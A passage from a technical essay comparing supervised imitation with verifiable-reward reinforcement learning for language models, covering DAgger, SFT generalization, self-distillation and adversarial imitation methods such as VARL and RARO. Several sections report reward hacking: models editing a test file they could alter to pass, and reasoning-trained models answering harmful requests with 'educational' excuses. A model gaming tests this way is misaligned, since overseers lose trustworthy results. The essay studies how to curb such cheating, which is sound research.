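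De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an experiment with a realistic driving game. A network that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings than one that couldn't. But when the two networks drove, the one that could see the path covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing a model on demonstrations it hasn't seen can't reveal this fault, because the misleading clue is in those demonstrations too.

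Their remedy is to intervene. A developer can ask the expert what to do when the light is on and the road is clear. Alternatively, the developer can run policies that rely on different clues and favor the clues used by the policies that earn more reward. This second method uses a reward to interpret the demonstrations, so for a coding model it could help identify which clues matter for passing the tests, but it can't show which clues matter for a quality that the reward doesn't measure.

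Recorded coding sessions could mislead a model in a similar way. A programmer who has just opened one file often opens another, so a model might learn to keep opening files because it has just opened one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving and robot policies with this kind of fault, including one that learned that a stopped car stays stopped. Asking the expert again and again is a general but expensive remedy. Without it, each case has needed its own fix.

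### How small mistakes add up

A model that copies an expert also has to cope with its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach. Because one mistake can lead to many more, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be of order T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

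*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for a less extreme case. Suppose the correct steps alternate between left and right, and the learner does the opposite of its last step but fails to switch 1% of the time. After a failure, every step is wrong until it fails again. The chance of being wrong at step t is (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2, which adds up to about 29 mistakes on average over 100 steps. If the learner were given the correct previous step each time, it would average one.

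Ross and colleagues propose an interactive method called DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"). The learner attempts the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The developer adds these corrections to the demonstrations, retrains the learner on the combined data, and repeats. The bound then falls to order uTε, where u is how much worse one mistake makes the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a mistake cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's sales record, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

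A reviewer could do something close to this by correcting a model's own unfinished patches, which would supply the coaching that a dataset of finished patches lacks. Correcting them would take much more of the reviewer's time than collecting existing patches.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic bound can be improved under some conditions when a model copies using the logarithmic loss, as in SFT. The performance gap between model and expert grows only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. In general, interaction with the expert can't improve on that linear growth. In the paper's experiments, policies trained to copy a simulated walker and an Atari player didn't get worse as tasks got longer.

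Programmers don't meet these conditions, since two programmers may fix the same bug differently and no model represents either of them exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that errors can grow with length again when the model can't represent the expert. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the model faces the same situations as the expert. T²ε therefore describes the worst case and doesn't predict how much error a particular model will make.

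### When the rule changes after training

The best-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Chu and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and gave it some SFT before reinforcement learning, to stabilise the format of its answers. These are the results under the new rules, with navigation scored step by step:

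| Task | At the start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of collapse to ambiguous examples. If a king is worth 10 in every training prompt, the examples fit both "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth whatever the prompt says".

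Lin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model pushes boxes around a grid. They trained it with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then prompted it to use numbers instead. When they scored its answers as though the old words were still correct, it did almost as well as on the original task. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction.

Replacing the four commands with random words that changed from one training example to the next made SFT models much better at following new instructions. The varied prompts served the same purpose as the differently chosen bug in the patch example. When the training examples also included worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning, including on harder puzzles.

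### Perfect solutions leave out the dead ends

Finished solutions also leave out how to recover from a wrong turn, which a model needs to learn. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Wei and Kim (2026) treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. W branches lead from a fork to different endpoints, one of which is the target. Each branch has K sections in a row, each with L parallel routes across it. A model that enters the wrong branch has to find its way back to the fork.

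When a retreating model reaches the near end of a section, it can take one route back towards the fork or any of L routes forward again. Before post-training it chooses among them at random, so it usually turns round. SFT on shortest paths doesn't change this, because those paths never include a retreat. With W branches and K sections, the expected search time grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ. RLVR with a length penalty teaches the model to keep retreating, which reduces the time to the order of W × K. For three branches, three sections and five routes, these expressions give 375 and 9.

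Wei and Kim prove this for a very simple model whose next step depends only on its last one, so the numbers don't carry over to real language models. They also prove that SFT works as well as RLVR if the examples are an RLVR model's own searches, including the dead ends, so the problem is the perfect examples rather than SFT itself. Schoenfeld's students had the advantage of seeing their teacher's false starts.

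Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar effect in real models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems, using different solutions to the same problems:

| Solutions used for SFT | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | Quality of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
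| Short solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| A model's final solutions | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| The same solutions with the model's long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |

Training on long, trial-and-error reasoning about a simple arithmetic game also raised the mathematics score to 91.5%. This suggests that the model learned habits such as backtracking and checking, not just facts about the problems.

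The human-written solutions did worst on every measure in the table, which is a problem for the case for human demonstrations. But they were of mixed quality and some had missing steps, whereas Ren and colleagues had kept only the model-generated solutions with correct answers. The comparison shows that poor solutions are bad training material, but we can't tell from it how well careful human solutions would have done.

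SFT can also look worse than it is if developers stop training too early. After one pass through the long reasoning examples, the model had improved at mathematics but become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at both.

### Twelve hundred answers from a generator

SFT did much better than reinforcement learning in an experiment by Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Each task describes a faulty training run for an AI model, with its settings and extracts from its logs. The model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings, and a program gives partial credit. Sagtani and Garg trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 correct answers and then used GRPO for 60 steps. The average scores, out of 1, were:

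| Test | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks like those in training | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| Tasks with new wording and variants | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |

On the task types chosen in advance for the comparison, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard test, with a confidence interval that included zero. It added 0.33 points on the varied test, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

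The errors that remained after SFT help explain why GRPO added so little. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model hadn't fully solved, its three attempts earned the same score. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with identical scores. The experiment used one small model, a single training seed and a short run of GRPO, and a longer run might have added more.

The program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers, so the demonstrations were also as good as they could be. They contained everything the test required, and even the varied test came from the same family of tasks. In contrast, Chu and colleagues' test changed a rule that had stayed fixed during training, and Wei and Kim's required a skill that never appears in perfect paths. SFT seems to do well when the examples contain what the test requires and vary in the same ways. RLVR has an advantage when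 the model has to work out for itself how to search or recover.

### Demonstrations from the model's own relatives

The source of the demonstrations also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. Solutions from the model's own reinforcement-trained version worked better than those from a larger, stronger model, presumably because they were closer to what the model would have written.

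Part of the remaining gap arose because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem and SFT only one. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It did better when 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from the stronger one. The larger datasets covered more of the rarely used solution methods, and those methods helped on the new tasks.

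The best examples for accuracy came mostly from a model trained with RLVR, which is a problem for anyone who wants demonstrations to restore what RLVR left out. If RLVR narrowed that model's methods or taught it to write bloated patches, its solutions will pass those habits on. Human patches may contain the missing qualities, but they are further from what the model being trained would write. They may also be harder to learn from, based on Hou and colleagues' evidence.

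Nearly all of these comparisons measure accuracy, so they provide little direct evidence about style, judgment or norms. Ren and colleagues' wider tests show why accuracy is a poor substitute. The examples that produced the best mathematics score didn't produce the best open-ended answers, as scored by a reward model. Training on long reasoning also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, often with excuses that nobody had put in the mathematics examples. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67% of its responses to these requests, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% for the base model.

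The evidence for patch size is more direct, since Damani and colleagues' models learned from human fixes to make small edits. Researchers would need a different set of bugs to establish whether those models learned a preference for small edits or just the usual length of a competition fix.

### A model that corrects itself with a demonstration in view

In 2026, researchers tried to combine demonstrations with training on the model's own outputs. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approach relies on a model sometimes being better at judging a continuation than at writing one unaided. A worked example in the prompt may improve its judgment further.

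On-policy self-distillation uses two copies of one model. The "student" sees only the task x and writes an attempt y. The "teacher" sees the task and a demonstration h, and computes what it would have written next at each point of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One version of the objective is:

minimise over θ the average of Σₜ KL( πθ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, h, y₍<t₎) ), for attempts y from πθ

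Here y₍<t₎ is the attempt up to token t. In the shop example, the student might begin its patch by checking whether `sales` is a list. A teacher with the human one-line patch in its prompt would probably give that opening a low probability and the corrected loop a high one. The student would then learn to start with the loop, without having to reproduce every token of the human patch. Like DAgger, the method corrects the student in situations the student itself reached, but no expert has to be present.

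*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) reports that this method learned new skills and knowledge more accurately than SFT and caused much less forgetting. A single model could also learn several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. The reduced forgetting fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own outputs preserves more of its old abilities.

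Results on reasoning are less encouraging. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, re-ran two versions of the method. In one, the teacher is given one of the model's own successful attempts, along with any error messages. In an earlier study, this version beat GRPO on programming, but the study used the same problems for training and testing. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems for testing. On these, GRPO raised the accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while self-distillation lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

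In the other version, from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the solution hardly changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the benefit came from running the teacher in a long-reasoning mode, which the student then imitated. They also cite evidence that a teacher that has seen the answer rarely expresses doubt with words such as "wait", so the student gets worse at correcting itself. The perfect paths in Wei and Kim's graph cause a similar problem.

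None of these experiments tests the qualities that verifiable rewards leave out. Self-distillation may suit those qualities better than it suits mathematics, because a model can often solve a math problem without seeing the solution but needs examples to follow a project's naming scheme. The teacher still has to infer why the human wrote the patch that way, and a single small patch is consistent with many reasons. To narrow these down, a developer could give the teacher several patches written under different conditions, including one written in familiar code with no deadline.

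## Turning demonstrations into a reward alongside the check

Developers usually run SFT first and RLVR afterwards. But RLVR gives every passing patch the same reward, so it doesn't favor the small patches that SFT taught. Developers can instead turn the demonstrations into a second reward and apply it at the same time as the tests. This directly tests the fifth premise, because the model should become both more accurate and more like the demonstrators in the same training run.

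### Imitation with a discriminator

The usual way to get a reward from demonstrations is adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* for control tasks such as making a simulated humanoid move. Two models train against each other in a loop:

1. The policy attempts the task, which produces a record of the situations it reached and the actions it took.
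2. A discriminator trains to tell these records from the expert's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for behavior that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

If the discriminator is as good as possible at each stage, adversarial imitation brings the policy closer to the expert in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. SFT trains only on situations the expert reached. Under adversarial imitation, the policy earns less reward when it drifts into situations the expert never reached, so it learns to avoid them.

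Ho and Ermon tried this on nine simulated tasks, using other trained policies as the experts. On the humanoid task, the adversarial method matched the expert with every amount of data they tested, while plain copying never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Plain copying needed fewer demonstrations on one simpler robot-arm task. The adversarial method saves demonstrations but not computing, because it needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

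Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, applied adversarial imitation to recordings of people moving. They noted that reinforcement learning with simple rewards tends to produce stereotyped movements unlike a person's. The body gets where it should but moves oddly, which is an early version of the complaint about RLVR. Adversarial imitation produced humanlike movement from a limited set of recordings.

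### Christiano's game

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a variation Paul Christiano proposed for cases where an AI system can't do a task the way a person does it. A person might build a tower by stacking blocks quickly and almost never knock it over. A clumsier robot that copies the speed will knock the tower over every time. The robot could succeed by going slowly, but the person never demonstrates that.

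In this game, an AI system called Eva has to guess whether an output came from Hugh, a person, or Arthur, the AI system in training. Arthur's only aim is to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he would start stacking more slowly. Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Arthur then has to succeed too, because failing would show Eva that he isn't Hugh.

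The game can fail if Hugh and Arthur have no method in common. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, for example, Eva can always tell them apart.

Christiano hoped to combine the benefits of imitation with those of rewarding whatever a user approves of. Arbital's *Reward engineering* also lists this combination as a promising application. He saw a safety advantage in the game because nothing in it rewards Arthur for affecting the world. Hugh alone decides how to achieve the task. A method that also rewards passing tests loses this protection, because the model is again rewarded for finding whatever makes the tests pass.

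### How VARL scores three patches

*Right in the Right Way* presents such a method, called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). In VARL, Damani and colleagues use a verifier to judge correctness and a discriminator to judge everything else. Each training step works like this:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and the verifier gives each attempt a score v of 1 or 0.
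2. A feature map reduces the outputs to whatever the developer wants to compare. For bug fixes, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code.
3. The discriminator gives each attempt a score d between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a person wrote it.
4. The reward is v × d, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human outputs and passing outputs from the policy.

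The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model with a small classifier added. Its training excludes failed attempts because the discriminator could otherwise learn to spot the policy by its errors, which the verifier already handles. Excluding them also means the policy can become more accurate than people without looking less human.

The best possible discriminator gives an output with particular features the score

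d = p_H / (p_H + p_M)

where p_H is the share of human outputs with those features and p_M is their share among the policy's passing outputs. Take the earlier figures for the shop bug. People fix such bugs with a small edit 95% of the time and a rewrite 5% of the time, while 69% of the model's passing patches are small edits and 31% are rewrites. If the discriminator sees only the kind of patch, a small edit scores 0.95/(0.95 + 0.69) ≈ 0.58 and a rewrite scores 0.05/(0.05 + 0.31) ≈ 0.14. Three sample patches would then earn these rewards:

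| Patch | v | d | Product (VARL) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line patch that passes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Rewrite that passes | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| One-line patch that fails | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The two passing patches no longer get the same reward. If four of the eight attempts are one-line patches that pass, one is a rewrite that passes and three fail, the mean reward is about 0.31. Damani and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.27 for the one-line patches, −0.17 for the rewrite and −0.31 for the failures. Training therefore makes the rewrite less likely even though it passed.

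These scores change as the policy does. Once 5% of the model's passing patches are rewrites, as in the human data, rewrites and other patches both score 0.5, and the reward no longer favors either. If the model stopped rewriting entirely, an occasional rewrite would score close to 1. The discriminator therefore pushes the model towards the human mixture, whereas a fixed penalty on patch size would keep pushing patches to get smaller. The method can also preserve variety, because the discriminator learns to give lower scores to anything the model does more often than humans do.

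### Why the rewards are multiplied

If the check result and the demonstration score d are added, a model can earn a good reward from one while doing badly on the other. Suppose an honest attempt passes the check 40% of the time and has d = 0.5, while a cheat always passes but has d = 0.02. The honest attempt then earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 on average and the cheat earns 1.02, so cheating gets the higher reward. If the two parts are multiplied instead, the honest attempt averages 0.20 and the cheat earns 0.02. Multiplying also means the developer doesn't have to choose a weight for each part.

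Damani and colleagues compared the two in practice. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where an edit that stays close to the original program also looks more human. It made a large difference on arithmetic puzzles whose test the model could tamper with, because a solution that tampered with the test still earned a reward under the sum.

Using d itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Some adversarial methods instead use its log odds, log[d/(1 − d)], which would be about −1.8 for the rewrite. A rewrite that passed would then get a lower reward than a patch that failed, so the model could increase its reward by getting the answer wrong.

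Damani and colleagues say that the product makes correctness the main objective. This is true of a single output, because a failed attempt always gets 0. But over many attempts, the average reward is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of similarity to people, so a model can raise it by trading some of one for more of the other.

In the earlier example, rewrites passed 90% of the time and local edits 50%. With the scores above, rewriting earns 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.13 on average and editing earns 0.5 × 0.58 ≈ 0.29, so training favors the style that fails more often. If neither style became more reliable, their average rewards would be equal when about 7% of attempts were rewrites, and the overall pass rate would have fallen from 58% to 53%. The fifth premise therefore depends on whether the model learns to make better small edits, which only an experiment can show.

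### Bug fixes the size of human ones

The bug-fixing experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the competition programs with human fixes described earlier. Damani and colleagues tested the models on 500 more programs, from problems not used in training. They measured edit size as the number of tokens inserted or deleted.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as RLVR did, and its edits closely matched the human fixes in size. RLVR's edits were far larger, probably because only VARL's reward encouraged the model to follow the instruction not to rewrite programs.

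The SFT model only half repaired the program with the mistaken exponent operator and the misused sort. The RLVR model wrote a new program that was also wrong. The VARL model produced a correct program by fixing the operator, moving the sort to its own line and leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

The model's reasoning was less impressive, as it wrote only that there might be an issue with the sorting or the logic and never mentioned the operator. The feature map removed the reasoning before the discriminator scored the output, so the comparison with human fixes could not reward or penalize the model's explanations. The human fixes also contained no explanations to copy.

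Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score alone. The model made small edits but became no more accurate. Christiano's assumption that the evaluator can distinguish success from failure evidently didn't hold here. A person's habit of making small changes is visible in every fix, but detecting whether a fix worked would require the discriminator to work out what each program does.

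This is the best evidence for the fifth premise, and nobody had to specify for the discriminator that patch size mattered. But size was the only omitted quality the experiment measured. Competition programs are short and nobody maintains them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model would put a check in the right part of a large project. In the nushell example, the better patch changed more files than the worse one.

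### Stories judged by another model

For the second experiment, Damani and colleagues took 25,000 stories that people had written in response to Reddit prompts and that readers had scored highly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting with SFT. No program can verify that a story is good, so Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared each generated story with the human one, and v was 1 if Gemini picked the generated story. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation with a different prompt.

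VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories were much less varied. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Thirty percent of RLVR's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other models. In one RLVR story about humans arriving through a portal, the sky turns yellow and then black, stones groan, and a crowd's eyes shine red as coal.

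SFT alone lowered the win rate and moved the stories further from the mix of features found in human stories. Its stories resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and fell into loops. Training on the discriminator's score alone avoided these problems and improved the win rate a little, probably because the model got feedback on its own stories.

The experiment is weaker evidence about checkable rewards than the bug fixes are, since its "check" was another model's preferences. Those preferences may be why training rewarded ominous, overwritten stories in the first place. The measure of human-likeness also overlaps with the training, because the discriminator saw Gemini's summaries of each story's tone and descriptive richness, and the final evaluation measured both. Sentence rhythm, which would mostly disappear in a summary, might not have improved. And with a win rate of 22%,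 the model's stories still lost to the human ones nearly four times out of five when GPT-5.5 judged them.

### A test that the model can edit

The third experiment gave the model a reason to cheat. In each puzzle, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It received one file for its solution and another containing the test, and had to return both with the test unchanged. The training reward came from running the solution against the returned copy of the test, so the model could pass by altering that copy. Damani and colleagues measured cheating as the gap between this reward and the result on the original test.

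RLVR soon taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the test instead. VARL raised the share of puzzles the model actually solved from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original test, and the model cheated only 1% of the time. In one example, it had to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, and it tried and rejected eleven combinations before finding 54/2 + 29.

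Cheating began to spread around the 30th training step but soon fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once cheats became common, the discriminator learned to classify them as model outputs. The formula for d supports this explanation. A tenth of the demonstrations were cheats, so if every passing output were a cheat, a cheat would score 0.1/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09 and an honest solution would score close to 1.

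The same formula implies that some cheating should remain under VARL. If the model's outputs matched the demonstrations perfectly, a tenth of those that passed would be cheats. The observed rate was lower, at 1%, perhaps because the SFT model already cheated rarely and training lasted only about 117 steps. If most of the demonstrations had been cheats, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating.

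This experiment shows that good examples can restrain cheating, but the demonstrations came from o4-mini, so it isn't evidence about human demonstrations in particular. It also doesn't show that the model learned to respect the task, since the model may have learned only that altering test files earns no reward.

### Why the KL penalty was a poor substitute

Damani and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler alternative, SFT followed by RLVR with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to one that has just learned from the demonstrations. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and every version cheated on the puzzles more than 96% of the time.

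The result would have been much better at the KL optimum, where cheats and honest solutions keep their original ratio. If the SFT model cheats on 1% of attempts and honestly solves 20%, about 5% of passing outputs at the optimum would be cheats. The real models probably learned cheating as one habit that works on every puzzle, but had to find honest solutions one at a time. Going from 1% cheating to 100% produces a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 for the whole output. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while the pass rate rises by 0.79.

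Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to measuring closeness to the SFT model token by token. A cheating output can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so it can stay close by that measure. The discriminator evaluates the whole output, so it can respond to the one altered line that matters.

In this example, the penalty would outweigh the gain from cheating only if β were above about 0.17, far higher than any value tested. The experiment therefore shows that penalties of the usual size fail, but not whether a much larger one could work. A penalty that large would probably also slow down honest learning. On the stories, β = 0.01 kept the model somewhat closer to human writing but limited the win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's.

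The story experiment shows another weakness of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which had already moved away from the human mixture and begun to write in loops. The discriminator compares the policy directly with the human stories, so it doesn't inherit the SFT model's mistakes.

### Someone has to choose what to imitate

The discriminator learns whatever difference is easiest to detect, whether or not it matters. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and the length swung widely during training. Win rates in training were also lower than when the discriminator saw summaries.

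The summaries solved this problem, but somebody had to decide what they should contain. Damani and colleagues asked for five topics, including plot, characters and style. This partly supports the rival view, because a developer still has to name the qualities at least roughly. But naming tone as a topic is much easier than specifying how often stories should be dark, funny or hopeful, and the human stories supplied those frequencies. For bug fixes, the developer only had to remove the reasoning.

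A discriminator also can't reward a quality it can't detect. Christiano's example is a system that should draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The system needs only one picture to copy, but checking for originality might require comparing the drawing with every existing picture. Similarly, a discriminator that sees only a patch can't tell whether the programmer copied it from a project whose licence forbids that.

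Training two models against each other is also unstable. If the discriminator becomes too good, it gives nearly all of the policy's outputs a score close to 0, and the policy can't tell which of them were better. Christiano had already noted that the two sides need to stay roughly equal. Damani and colleagues used several measures to achieve this:

- The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps.
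- It stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs was above 80%.
- Half of its examples of the policy's work came from earlier in training, so that it wouldn't forget old habits and let the policy return to them.

They say these measures reduced the instability without eliminating it. All three models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and each experiment used at least 15,000 demonstrations. A company with a few hundred carefully reviewed patches couldn't assume the method would work for it.

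### Training without a verifier

Other researchers have removed the verifier and tried to learn everything from demonstrations. Their results help show how much information about correctness the demonstrations contain.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), in which one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives that answer and the expert's, unlabeled, and reasons about which one the expert wrote. It can also call a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

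Comparing answers matters because a critic that sees one at a time has less evidence to judge by as the policy improves, and eventually has to guess. Guessing between two answers gives the critic an average reward of 0.5. If the reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the settings that worked well, the critic should call a tie unless its chance of choosing correctly is above 55%.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on arithmetic puzzles in which four numbers must make 24, on a collection of harder mathematics problems called DeepMath, and on poetry. GPT-5 judged the poems against the experts' poems:

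| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | no verifier |

RARO achieved about 94% of RLVR's improvement on the puzzles and 60% on DeepMath. This difference makes sense because a critic can recover more of the correctness signal when answers are easy to check. Anyone can check a puzzle answer by doing the arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the whole problem.

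The comparison with SFT isn't entirely fair, because RARO's models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, while the SFT models learned to produce the expert's answer directly. Cai and colleagues also tried SFT on answers with reasoning added by the untrained model. This reached 48.6% on DeepMath, closer to RARO but still well below it. On the puzzles, RARO's model learned to try combinations and back out of bad ones, which the SFT model didn't do.

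For mathematics, the demonstrations also include final answers, which can serve almost as a verifier. If the policy gives the same final answer as the expert, the critic has little basis for preferring either one, so matching that answer reliably earns the reward for a tie, much as it would earn the reward from an ordinary answer check. Poems have no such answer to match. GPT-5 rated RARO's poems much better than SFT's, but it graded them on adherence to the prompt and literary quality, so the result doesn't show that the poems became more like human poems.

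### How much correctness the demonstrations carry

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) explicitly uses answer matching to train a discriminator that separates good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted, such as a changed number. The policy then trains on the discriminator's scores.

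They tested three models on school mathematics, difficult questions from many subjects, and medical questions. The learned reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations, though this counts the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which flatters the method. These are some of the results for the version that gives one score to a whole solution:

| Test | Model | SFT | Learned reward | Reward for correct answers |
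|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Many subjects | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| Many subjects | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| Medicine | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |

The gains were largest in school mathematics, the only one of the three tests with demonstrations written by people. It also requires the simplest reasoning, so the source of the demonstrations may not explain the larger gains. Scoring every token should give the policy more detailed feedback, but training this way was often unstable. On school mathematics, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way scored 38.4%, well below SFT.

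Another experiment shows that the information about correctness came largely from answer matching, which counts solutions that reach the expert's answer as good. Fanconi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without it, so the discriminator learned only to tell the expert's solutions from the policy's. Accuracy on school mathematics was 31%, compared with 56% with answer matching, and the correlation between the reward and correctness was 0.18 rather than 0.47. A discriminator that is free to use any difference seems to rely mostly on style, as it did with the bug fixes.

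RARO doesn't fully fit this pattern, because its critic learned a lot about correctness without being told to compare final answers. But unlike VARL's discriminator, RARO's critic could reason before deciding and had the expert's answer to compare with. Removing the reasoning lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.9%, and removing the comparison lowered it to 36.9%. A critic that read a human fix next to the model's and reasoned about both might therefore have taught the model more about correctness than the discriminator did in the bug-fixing experiment.

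Even so, developers who have a verifier have good reason to keep it. Rewarding correct answers directly did better than the learned reward in all nine combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tested, and better than RARO on both tasks where Cai and colleagues could compare the two.

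## Asking for the missing quality or scoring it directly

The rival view is that a developer who can name a missing quality needs no demonstrations of it, because they can ask for it in the prompt with almost no effort, or add a score so that the model can practise it on its own attempts. Added scores have already worked for accurate confidence and for reasoning that affects the answer, without examples from people. Patch size is the best test of this view because researchers have tried requests, scores and examples on similar bugs.

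### Bugs with a known smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct Python functions and had a program break each one in one or two places, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept only the broken functions that failed their tests. Undoing these changes gives a known small fix, and half of these fixes change a single token.

Their measure, excess edit distance, is

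E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the broken function, G the original and M the model's repair. To get d, they count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one function body into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. The body of the buggy shop function has 21 tokens. The one-line patch inserts two more, so d(G, C) is 2/23, or about 0.09, and the patch has an excess of zero. The rewrite has 57 tokens and takes 49 changes to reach, so its excess is 0.86 − 0.09 = 0.77.

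As described earlier, this measure agreed with the majority of the three developers on which patch was easier to review. It also agreed with the majority in 96.9% of cases on which patch was more faithful to the original. A second measure, which counts the branches and nesting that a repair adds, matched their view of which patch was easier to review only 73% of the time.

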